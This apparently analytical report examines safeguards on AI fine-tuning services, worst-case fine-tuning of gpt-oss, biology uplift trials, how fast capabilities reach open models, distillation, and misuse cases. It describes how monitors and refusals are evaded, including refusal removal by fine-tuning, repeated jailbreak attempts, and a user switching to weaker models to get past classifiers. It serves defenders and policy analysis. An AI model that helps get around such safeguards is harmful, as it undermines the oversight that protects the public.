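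A larger gap is that neither list has a category for biological weapons or hacking, the subjects on which OpenAI bases its ratings of its own models. OpenAI's category for illegal acts could include both, but a test that must also cover crimes like shoplifting may contain few questions about either. A model can also pass every refusal test and still be broadly misaligned, as the versions of GPT-4o trained on insecure code were. Both companies sensibly tell customers to run further tests of their own or to look closely at the results, but many customers won't have the staff to do this.

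OpenAI and Microsoft keep the copies of a fine-tuned model saved after each of the last three passes through the data. If the final model fails a test, the customer can test an earlier copy instead of retraining. This may help only a little, because refusals often weaken early in training.

### Automated auditing

Testers use a fixed set of questions to check for failures they expect. An auditing agent is a language model that investigates another model, choosing each question based on what it has found so far. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) describes one built for fine-tuning services. The agent can read the training data, question the model before and after fine-tuning, and compare the two versions. It then gives the fine-tuning job a risk score.

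Researchers tested an auditing agent on eight kinds of malicious fine-tuning from earlier research and on five harmless fine-tuned models, in more than 1,400 audits. With its best set of tools, the agent detected 56.2% of the malicious jobs and wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless ones. It caught some attacks that data screening and ordinary safety tests had missed. It still had difficulty judging harmless training that had slightly weakened a model's safety.

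Whether 56.2% is good depends on how rare malicious jobs are. Imagine a service that runs 10,000 jobs, of which 10 are malicious.

| | Jobs | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 10 | 5.6 |
| Harmless | 9,990 | 99.9 |

The agent would flag about 106 jobs, and only one in 19 of those would be malicious. A provider could not reasonably ban everyone it flagged, but it could have a person review those 106 jobs instead of all 10,000. The rate of 10 malicious jobs in 10,000 is invented, since no provider publishes one. Five harmless models are also a narrow basis for estimating false alarms across the thousands of different things customers do.

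The protection that auditing gives also depends on the identity check that comes before it. If an attacker can open a new account after each rejection, and each attempt has the same 56.2% chance of detection, the chance that at least one of three attempts gets through is 1 − 0.562³ ≈ 0.82. If the identity check keeps the attacker out after the first rejection, the chance is 0.44 with the same auditing agent.

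### Watching the answers

A provider's output classifier stays in place after a customer fine-tunes the model, as long as the provider also applies it to fine-tuned copies. This may be the most valuable check against deliberate misuse, because a classifier that reads only the text of requests and answers does not depend on the model refusing.

The best published detection rates, such as OpenAI's for its GPT-5.6 monitor, were measured on ordinary models. Nobody has published equivalent figures for a fine-tuned copy, whose answers may differ in style or format from the classifier's training data. Activation classifiers are a greater worry because fine-tuning changes the activations they read. The probes of Cao and colleagues kept working after harmless fine-tuning, but a provider would need to repeat that test on deliberately altered models.

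Repeated attempts give an attacker more chances to jailbreak a model, but they also give the provider more chances to detect the attacker, which helps if detection has consequences. A person who wants serious help with an attack will usually need more than one answer, and the provider has to catch only one of the conversations to start looking at the account. OpenAI's monitor caught 80.6% of the hard cybersecurity cases. At that rate, it would miss all of three independent conversations with probability 0.194³ ≈ 0.007. The true probability is higher because the conversations aren't independent in practice, and a monitor that misses a subject once will tend to miss it again.

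To act on a violation, the provider has to know who committed it, but its customer is often a company with thousands of users. Since 11 November 2026, Google Cloud has let companies attach an anonymous label for each end user to their requests. Google can then trace a violation to one person and avoid acting against the whole project. Because the company supplies the labels, they help most when an honest company has a dishonest user.

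Classifiers screen for dangerous subjects, so they can miss a misaligned model that gives bad financial advice or writes insecure code, which may never involve these subjects. They also block some legitimate work, which is a particular problem for customers who fine-tuned a model for medicine or security.

### Withdrawing a model

Finally, a provider can switch off a fine-tuned copy. This works completely and immediately because the weights never left the provider's machines. OpenAI can retire every fine-tuned version of GPT-4.1 on a single day in January this way. But switching a copy off can't undo the answers people have already received, and somebody has to notice the problem first.

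Providers retire fine-tuned models at different speeds. OpenAI's own service retires a fine-tuned model along with its base model. On Microsoft's service, a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 can run for a year after training on the base model stops, according to the schedule in davevoutila's announcement. Microsoft listed the GPT-4.1 family for retirement on 14 October 2026, so by that schedule some fine-tuned copies will last until October 2027, nine months after OpenAI's are gone. Customers value the extra time, but it also keeps copies with older safety training in use longer, and a provider that finds a flaw in the base model has to deal with every model fine-tuned from it.

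### When the customer can take the weights away

These records and tests depend on the fine-tuned model staying on the service. Customers can't download fine-tuned versions of OpenAI's, Google's and Anthropic's closed models, but they don't have to stay with a service if the model is open-weight. Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* describes LoRA and full fine-tuning for models such as Llama 3.1, and Microsoft offers fine-tuning for gpt-oss-20b and others. Even if a service didn't let customers download the fine-tuned model, they could download the original and repeat the training elsewhere with the same data.

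Once a customer downloads the weights, the provider can no longer run its output classifier, monitor the customer's use of the model or withdraw the model. It also can't repeat the identity check and data scan it did earlier. Its test of the finished model remains accurate only until someone trains the model further, which costs a few dollars and leaves no record with the provider.

A person whose fine-tuning job Microsoft rejects on gpt-oss-20b can rent a chip and run the job without anyone's approval. For open-weight models, a service's checks therefore mainly protect customers who want that protection. The checks are still useful, because testing the finished model before its public release would catch many cases where fine-tuning had accidentally removed refusals.

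By the same reasoning, the effect of OpenAI's withdrawal on safety depends on what its customers do next. Those who switch to Luna with longer prompts will use a model with its refusals intact and the provider's monitoring in place. Sawers notes that LoRA on open models remains fully available. Customers who choose that option and run the model themselves will lose the provider's monitoring altogether. No one has published figures on how many customers are choosing each option.

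## Worst-case tests by developers and trials with people

To test whether a model's help would bring anyone closer to causing harm, which refusal rates don't measure, OpenAI has tried to make a model as dangerous as possible by fine-tuning it. Other researchers have given models to people with little training in biology and measured what those people could then do.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

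Before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to estimate the worst that anyone could do with them. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who has technical experts, good training software and a computing budget of at least $1 million, but who could not train an equally good model from scratch. The researchers took the attacker's role and trained gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models, with OpenAI's own methods. Removing refusals costs a few hundred dollars at most, so the test mainly explores what a far richer attacker could add.

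The researchers made one version that refused close to 0% of unsafe requests but kept its general ability. They trained a second to be as good as possible at biology, with a web browser and specialist datasets, and a third to be as good as possible at hacking, with a command line and 264 practice challenges. OpenAI kept all three private.

OpenAI compared the biology version of its fine-tuned gpt-oss with three open-weight models that anyone could already download (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with a version of its closed model o3 that did not refuse. OpenAI had rated o3 below High in biology. If the fine-tuned gpt-oss did no better than o3, OpenAI could argue that gpt-oss was below High too.

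| Biology test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Against the open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge: multiple-choice questions on know-how that is hard to look up | 1 point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA: finding errors in laboratory instructions | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| Gryphon Free Response: long answers on the stages of making a biological threat | Lower | Too close to call |
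| TroubleshootingBench: explaining why an experiment failed | Lower | Clearly higher |

The released gpt-oss scored zero on the Gryphon questions because it refused them, while the fine-tuned version beat the experts' score of about 20%. On ProtocolQA, the fine-tuned version scored below the experts' 54%, even after training on data the researchers had made for that purpose. SecureBio ran four more tests, on which the fine-tuned version averaged about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points more than DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

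The hacking version did slightly better than the original on professional-level capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver must break into a system and retrieve hidden text, but the difference was within the margin of error. In five simulated computer networks, no model, including o3, succeeded without hints. Wallace and colleagues point out that gpt-oss had never refused these challenges, so there were no refusals to remove. It mostly failed for general reasons, such as misjudging time limits or giving up on a promising approach, and OpenAI had already trained it heavily in the skills needed to avoid such mistakes.

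This study also found that the data filtering in gpt-oss was ineffective. OpenAI had roughly halved several biology datasets in gpt-oss's pretraining, but not in that of o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability. The two models still scored about the same on biology once neither refused. This is weak evidence against filtering in general, because about half of each filtered dataset remained.

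According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers reviewed the results and concluded that gpt-oss had not reached the High capability level in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. On most of the biology tests, at least one other open-weight model already scored as well as gpt-oss, or nearly as well. Both findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

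### How far the test can be trusted

Wallace and colleagues admit that they may have underestimated how capable gpt-oss can become. They used small training sets and simple tools, and did not try further pretraining on the biology data that OpenAI had filtered out. They also didn't fine-tune the rival open models, which probably made gpt-oss seem to add more risk than it did.

METR (2025), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed the method before the release and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI says it adopted nine, while METR counts eight, including five of the six it considered urgent. OpenAI limited the review to suggestions it could carry out in 14 working days, and it did not ask METR whether releasing the weights was a good idea. METR also worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish.

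METR still objects that OpenAI has never published the scores at which it would rate a model High. OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but did not share them. This matters because the case for releasing gpt-oss relies on o3 being below the High threshold, and METR describes o3 as close to it. Outsiders can see that the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored below o3 on most tests, but not how far below the threshold it was.

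### Later open-weight models

Casper and colleagues selected popular open-weight models in October 2025 and looked at what the developers had reported. To their knowledge, gpt-oss was the only leading open-weight model whose developer had reported a test of this kind before release. Tse and colleagues have since called such tests a necessary step.

In November 2026, Reflection AI released Beam, an open-weight model with 501 billion weights. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) rates Beam as a limited risk in biology, chemistry, cybersecurity and loss of control, based mainly on comparisons with other open-weight models. Reflection AI ran the evaluations behind these ratings on Beam with its safety training in place, and the report doesn't describe any that used a version fine-tuned for harm.

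Beam scored 61% on 100 questions about laboratory work with dangerous pathogens, the highest of 13 open-weight models, although the top five were within a point of each other. Even a score of 31% is above the median for expert biologists on questions in their own field. Refusals were counted as wrong answers, so a version of Beam that never refused might have scored higher.

Many open-weight models, though, have few refusals to remove. Reflection AI also sent the 13 models 398 high-risk biology requests that SecureBio thinks they should turn down. Beam refused 64.6%, and only Muse Glimmer refused more. Ten of the 13 refused 35.9% or fewer. For refusals, an ordinary test of one of those ten is fairly close to a worst-case test. It doesn't measure what an attacker could gain from extra training in biology. That gain may be small, since most of the improvement in biology in OpenAI's test came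 from removing refusals and adding a browser. But that test covered one model in 2025, and I would not want a developer to assume the same of the next one.

### Trials of planning and answering questions

Reflection AI also ran a trial with 20 participants who had no science background. It gave ten of them Beam and ten Kimi K3, and asked them to write a plan for reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus in a laboratory. They had five hours and could use only their assigned model. An expert marked the plans. The Kimi group averaged 6.6 points and the Beam group 0.4, but 17 of the 20 participants scored zero, and one Kimi user with 56 points accounted for about 85% of that group's total.

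Reflection AI concludes that neither model gives novices material help. The trial can't support that conclusion because it had no comparison group working without a model. Its groups of ten people were also very small. Beam's lower score might come as much from its refusals as from a lack of knowledge, in which case a fine-tuned copy could do better.

Earlier trials did include a group with only the internet. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes an OpenAI evaluation in which 100 participants worked on tasks related to creating a biological threat. Participants with access to GPT-4 were at most slightly more accurate than those with only the internet, and the difference was not statistically significant. In an exercise by the research organisation RAND, teams that planned attacks with a language model produced plans about as viable as those of teams without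 one.

Newer models help novices a great deal in answering biology questions. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17% across a range of biology tests. The paper calls this 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), and accuracy was about three and a half times as high with models as without. The exception was a test of long-form virology answers, where novices with models scored 0.534 and those without scored 0.582, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

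### A trial in a laboratory

Most earlier trials only asked participants to make plans or answer questions, and the few in laboratories were short or had ten participants or fewer. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had 153 novices work in a laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

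The participants practised measuring small volumes of liquid, then tried to grow human cells, assemble DNA, produce a harmless virus and measure RNA. Together, these tasks represent the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught the participants how to do them, and they had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The models were the best that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI offered at the time, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, with the safety classifiers off.

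The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with models making success anywhere from about a quarter as likely to more than twice as likely.

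The trial was too small to settle the matter because so few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to succeed. At the success rates they saw, a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The rest of the data show signs of a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and the model group succeeded about six days sooner. People with models also more often completed 21 of the 22 steps in the procedures. When the researchers pooled all five tasks after the trial, they estimated that models raise the success rate on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. Even an increase at the top of that range would fall well short of turning novices into virologists, but it would matter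 if many people were trying.

This was surprising given the models' exam results. One of the trial's authors notes in an article published by METR (2026) that o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. One explanation is that laboratory work depends on skills that are hard to learn from text. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, and those who used the models more did no better at growing cells.

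Another explanation is that the models gave bad advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) re-examined the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks for the DNA task. Before doing any lab work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA and the right method of joining them, a problem that a computer can solve. The original analysis counted 56 people in the model group as having requested the correct materials, but many of them also requested wrong pieces and used them. Only 29 began their last attempt with a design that could have worked. Twelve of those 29 succeeded, or 41%, compared with 21% of the original 56.

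That makes the hands-on part look less difficult. If 41% of all 60 people who requested materials had succeeded, there would have been about 25 successes instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory. Still, Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back, and handle badly written prompts better.

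The trial ended in August 2025 and Hong and colleagues published it in February 2026, so it was soon out of date. By the time of the reanalysis, the models in it were more than a year old. It is still good evidence about mid-2025 models, but it is a poor basis for reassurance about current ones. It also left out some obstacles that a real attacker would face, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. Reflection AI says it is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

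### Cheap repeated attempts

Most of these tests give a model one or a few tries, but falling prices allow many more. A model that succeeds on 2% of independent attempts has a 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87 chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred, by the same calculation as for repeated jailbreaks. The table assumes each attempt uses as many tokens as the coding job priced earlier for GPT-6 Luna and Claude Opus 5.5.

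| Attempts | Chance of at least one success | Cost on Luna | Cost on Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | $0.30 | $12 |
| 10 | 18% | $3 | $120 |
| 40 | 55% | $12 | $480 |
| 100 | 87% | $30 | $1,200 |

One attempt with Opus costs as much as 40 with Luna. If Luna succeeded on 2% of attempts, 40 attempts would have about a 55% chance of at least one success, so Opus would need to succeed more than 55% of the time on a single attempt to be the better buy. Tests of hacking agents often don't give each model the same budget. In Reflection AI's comparison, for example, every model could issue up to 1,000 commands per challenge, whatever those commands cost. The best two models solved 31 of the 50 challenges, but the ranking could be quite different at equal spending.

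The table overstates the attacker's chances, however, because real attempts are not independent. Suppose a model succeeds half the time on 4% of targets and never on the rest. Its average success rate is still 2%, but a hundred attempts on a randomly chosen target have only about a 4% chance of producing at least one success, because on most targets the model lacks a skill it needs and trying again doesn't supply it. Attempts by the same model also tend to share mistakes.

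On a task about getting DNA orders past suppliers' safety screening, Beam averaged 27.9% and ranked eleventh of 13 models. It scored 51.6% and ranked fifth when only the best of three attempts at each target counted. Wallace and colleagues estimated from a fitted curve that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional hacking challenges. They thought a well-resourced attacker might manage that many attempts while searching a private copy of some software for flaws, but that the number would probably deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

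Repetition also helps only if the attacker can tell which attempt worked. A program can check whether a hacking tool got into a system. In biology, Wallace and colleagues asked gpt-oss the same question many times and took the most common answer, but this did not improve its scores. A cheap model can write a hundred laboratory plans for a few dollars, but somebody has to test them in the lab. The novices in the 2025 trial could repeat each task as often as they liked for eight weeks, but about 94% did not complete the three central tasks.

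## Measurements of how fast capabilities reach cheap and open models

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro was the strongest open-weight model on 3 December 2026. Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the closed model Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the strongest open-weight model from a US company, was 177 days behind. Other estimates of the gap between open and closed models range from about four to eight months, partly because researchers calculate it in different ways.

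### How researchers calculate the lag

Raschka takes the day an open model's weights became public and looks back to the first day a closed model had matched or beaten its score. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, that was 64 days when the weights came out on 4 November. The lag then grows by a day every day until a better open model appears, so an average over time is longer than the lag at launch. If a new open leader comes out every *G* days and is *L* days behind at launch, then

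average lag = L + G/2

With a launch lag of 64 days and a new leader every 60 days, the average would be 94 days.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, its researchers took the best open model available and looked for the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The average gap was four months. This test favours the open model, which counts as level if it comes out ahead in just 5% of statistical resamplings of the test results. When Epoch required the open model to have the higher score, which is closer to what most people would mean by catching up, the gap grew to six months.

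CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, borrows a method from school exams. It gives each model *i* an ability θ and each task *j* a difficulty δ, and fits both to the results with the formula

P(model i solves task j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

CAISI then scales ability so that each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model from April 2026, scored 800, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds by 10^(460/400) ≈ 14, so GPT-5.5 would solve about 93% of tasks that V4 Pro solves half the time. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months older. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found a smaller gap in June, when GLM-5.2 performed about as well as GPT-5.2, released six months earlier.

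Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) measures the gap by the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Closed models manage tasks 1.74 times as long as open ones do, and the length they can manage doubles every 5.5 months. The lag is therefore

5.5 × log₂(1.74) ≈ 4.4 months

In Mozilla's data, the task length for open models also doubles faster, every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months, but gaps of this kind have widened and narrowed before. Epoch measured an average gap of three months from January 2023 to October 2025, shorter than in 2026.

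| Estimate | Open model or period | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 3 December 2026 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | Average, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| Mozilla | Task length, September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 6 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | 8 months |

### Why the estimates differ

The choice of benchmarks can matter more than the formula. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro was about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only two months old. CAISI based its eight-month estimate on tests, some of them not public, that it chose before seeing the results.

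In PortBench, one of these private tests, a model has to rewrite a program in another programming language. V4 Pro scored 44%, Opus 4.6 scored 60% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On three mathematics competitions, V4 Pro scored 96% or 97% and GPT-5.5 scored between 96% and 100%. These competitions are now too easy to show much of a gap between the models.

Developers can also tune a model to well-known tests, deliberately or by training on similar material. Epoch AI notes evidence that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, so the lag may be longer than the four months it reports. Epoch AI also can't score unreleased models, and leading labs don't always release their best. The lag behind the labs' internal models is therefore probably longer than any of these figures.

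Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue against judging every model since the first chatbots by one fixed set of benchmarks, because each benchmark suits the models of its own period. An old test that every new model passes will make the gap seem to vanish.

### Cheap tiers and home computers

Epoch's scores also allow a rough estimate of the lag for cheap tiers of closed models. The table measures each lag from the release of the first leading model in Epoch's data that scored at least as high as the cheap model.

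| Cheap model | Released | ECI | Leading model that got there first | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | December 2025 | 150.9 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 1 month |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 2026 | 156.3 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026 | 3 months |
| GPT-5.4 mini | March 2026 | 148.7 | GPT-5, August 2025 | 7 months |
| GPT-5.4 nano | March 2026 | 146.2 | o3, April 2025 | 11 months |

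These delays are sensitive to small differences in score. Gemini 3 Flash beat GPT-5 by less than a point, and its delay would be four months if counted from GPT-5's release instead. Epoch's error range for Gemini 3 Flash is 144 to 158, which includes the scores of most models in the table. The pattern is still plausible, with the smallest tier, nano, furthest behind.

Cheap closed models and the best open ones can be about equally capable. CAISI gave GPT-5.4 mini 749 points and gave DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was released five weeks later, 800 points. The two also cost similar amounts to run. On the seven tests where CAISI compared costs, V4 Pro ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive than GPT-5.4 mini.

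Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an August 2025 analysis, which found that models small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card trailed the best models by a year or less. Epoch lists Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, from February 2026, as having 35 billion weights. Compressed to half a byte per weight, it would take up 17.5 gigabytes and fit on a good gaming card. It scored 144.9 on the ECI, a level OpenAI's o3 had passed ten months earlier. That score is for the version Alibaba runs on its own machines, and compression might lower it somewhat. A model that runs at home is therefore probably most of a year behind the best.

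### How distillation makes small models strong

Distillation is one reason small models improve so quickly. The developer has a teacher model answer prompts, such as mathematics problems and programming tasks. The developer then discards bad answers, such as code that fails its tests, and fine-tunes a student model to make the remaining answers more probable.

A developer that owns the teacher can use more than the finished text, because it can see the probability the teacher gave to every possible next token *v*. It then trains the student to make this quantity as small as possible:

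−Σ P_teacher(v) × log P_student(v)

Suppose the teacher is describing prices and gives "rose" a probability of 0.6, "climbed" 0.3 and "grew" 0.1. The written answer contains only one of these words, but from the probabilities the student can learn how well all three fit. A customer who uses the teacher through an API usually gets only the text.

The student also avoids a long search for correct solutions. A small model that solves a hard problem once in 1,000 attempts would need about that many to produce one correct solution to learn from, while a strong teacher may supply one on its first try, with the steps written out. Small models can often follow a method they would rarely find on their own. They still have less room for facts than large models, so distillation transfers skills such as working through a calculation better than broad knowledge.

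### The dispute over copying

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude without permission. It alleged that they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Earlier that month, OpenAI had complained about DeepSeek to a committee of the US Congress.

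Anthropic said it traced the accounts through network addresses and other technical data. It did not publish the underlying records, so outsiders can't check who was behind the accounts. Anthropic also competes with all three companies. Its countermeasures included classifiers to detect patterns typical of distillation, stricter checks on new accounts, and sharing its findings with other developers.

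If an exchange averages 1,000 tokens, the alleged 16 million exchanges would total 16 billion tokens, which is under 1% of the trillions used in pretraining but a lot for fine-tuning. DeepSeek's share would be 150 million tokens. Copying on this scale could noticeably improve particular skills, such as programming, but it can't explain how these companies built whole models that are only months behind.

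### Do refusals carry over?

A student model learns to refuse only if its training data includes refusals or its developer adds safety training. The teacher model has little to refuse in prompts chosen to teach mathematics or programming, so its answers contain few refusals for the student to copy. If the student could already refuse, training on those answers may weaken its refusals, as harmless fine-tuning often does. The student also does not inherit the teacher's output classifier.

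In tests, leading open-weight models refuse harmful requests inconsistently. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests in CAISI's tests, but it never refused on ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, found that simple techniques got past the safeguards of GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. These results don't isolate the effect of distillation, since a model's refusals also depend on how much safety training its own developer gave it.

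Research has also found that an open model can gain the ability to help with harmful tasks from harmless-looking outputs of a protected model. A provider that blocks every dangerous answer may therefore still pass on some dangerous ability.

### Do dangerous skills spread more slowly?

General benchmarks are a poor guide to danger if the most harmful skills are also the hardest to copy. Hacking is the best skill to test this on, because several groups have measured it directly.

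In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models 70 short hacking tasks and five attempts at each. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. It was almost seven months behind on simulated company networks, where a model has to carry out a long attack by itself. For most of 2025, AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months.

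Epoch AI has a separate index for hacking, built from about fifteen benchmarks that mostly test whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 scored 160 in October, between GPT-5.4 (157, released in March) and GPT-5.5 (162, released in April). That put it six to seven months behind those models, and the best closed models had reached 171 by then. Some of these scores rest on only a few tests. Hacking ability seems to reach open models about as fast as general ability, or a month or two later.

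However, average scores can hide how much models differ in their most dangerous capabilities. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested Kimi K3 in July on 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32%, with credit for partial progress, but it never ran code of its choice on the target, which is the most severe outcome. The best closed models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. On one of the simulated networks, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best US models.

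That supports the objection, but the extra delay was short. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and described it as the first model able to build sophisticated attacks from start to finish without help. Fasano and colleagues found strong abilities of the same kind in GLM-5.3, which Z.AI announced in August. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once in tests by the security firm Irregular, the best result the firm had seen from an open model. Kimi K3 had also finished the simulated network in one of its ten attempts, a success rate that may be enough for an attacker who can keep trying.

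There is less evidence on biology, and it is mixed. OpenAI released gpt-oss less than four months after o3, and a fine-tuned version matched o3 on only one of four biology tests. Kimi K2.5, by contrast, had about the same dual-use abilities as closed models released only about two months earlier. The gap was also small in CAISI's science tests, where GLM-5.2 scored 91% on a set of graduate-level questions and the best closed model scored 96%.

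These tests measure knowledge, which seems to spread at least as fast as general ability. They don't measure how fast the ability to guide someone through real laboratory work is spreading. In the 2025 trial with novices, even the best closed models gave no clear advantage on the central tasks, so there was no proven ability to track as it spread. Cheap and open models may lag further behind on the most dangerous biological skills, but nobody has tested this properly.

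### How much time safeguards buy

Once an equally capable open model is available without working safeguards, people can switch to it to avoid the safeguards on a closed model. If a closed model's safeguard holds for two years but open developers match the model in six months, the safeguard protects against anyone willing and able to switch for about six months. AISI calls this period a preparation time for defenders.

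Fasano and colleagues report that Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. The researchers judged that similarly capable models had arrived by late September. Epoch's index suggests that Mythos Preview's lead lasts slightly longer, since it scores the model at 165, still five points above GLM-5.3. Developers of open models can also give defenders a little more time. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.AI delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards.

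Finding a flaw uses up only part of the time. Defenders also have to get access to the model, write a repair and deliver it to users:

time to spare = lag − (access + finding + repair + delivery)

If the lag is six months, and defenders need one month to get access, two to find flaws, one to fix them and one to deliver the fixes, they finish a month early. If delivery takes three months, as it easily might for hospital equipment or factory machines, they finish a month late.

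Delivering repairs is also risky, because a published repair shows where the flaw was. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, report that GLM-5.3 used repairs that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users to produce working attacks on six recent Firefox releases. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing. Defenders who find thousands of flaws with a closed model must therefore get the repairs installed quickly, or they may help attackers who have an open model.

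Attacks may also be cheaper by the time open models catch up. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid $12.50 per task for Claude Opus 4.5 and estimated $0.28 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was released five months later. The delay gives defenders time, but many more people can afford to use these capabilities once open models have them.

Restricting a model also hurts defenders, since most of them aren't on the list of trusted users. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can then stop millions. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, replies that a criminal group can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Delangue has a good point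 about companies with skilled security staff, but for organisations that take months to install an update, a delay before an open release helps more than access to the model.

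## Reported misuse of cheap and modified models

Criminals and state agencies have misused cheap models, flagship models and downloaded ones, sometimes several in one operation. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company shut down between December 2025 and August 2026 and identifies the models used in some of them. Anthropic picked these cases because they were unusual, so the cases don't show how common each kind of misuse is.

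### Which models offenders used

| Case | Models | What the models contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Research on adapting bird flu to mammals | Claude Sonnet 4, then Haiku 4.5 | Data analysis, study design and editing |
| Grant application for research on poxviruses | Claude Opus 5 | A complete draft in about an hour |
| Malware and phishing pages aimed at Iranians | Claude, through free accounts | Code and testing |
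| Phone surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service | Claude to build it, local models to run it | Software engineering, then reports on individuals |
| Network of fake dating apps | Claude, plus a small model and an image model from other companies | More than 4,700 invented people, suggested replies and pictures |
| Swarm of attack drones, developed in Russia | Claude to write the software, a small language model on each drone | Code, and a system to choose between attacking, observing and returning |

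Anthropic's biology classifiers blocked the bird flu researcher's questions on its stronger models, so the researcher exchanged thousands of messages with two weaker models with lighter safeguards. This is a real case of misuse moving to a cheap, less protected tier. Anthropic judged that the two models gave limited help, mostly clerical, because neither could do biology at an expert's level. Anthropic doesn't say that the researcher, a working scientist, meant any harm. The case gives some support to lighter safeguards for weaker models.

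By contrast, someone used Opus 5, a far stronger model, to write the poxvirus application. The classifiers allowed it because the project was about weakening a virus, but the same knowledge could help someone trying to strengthen one.

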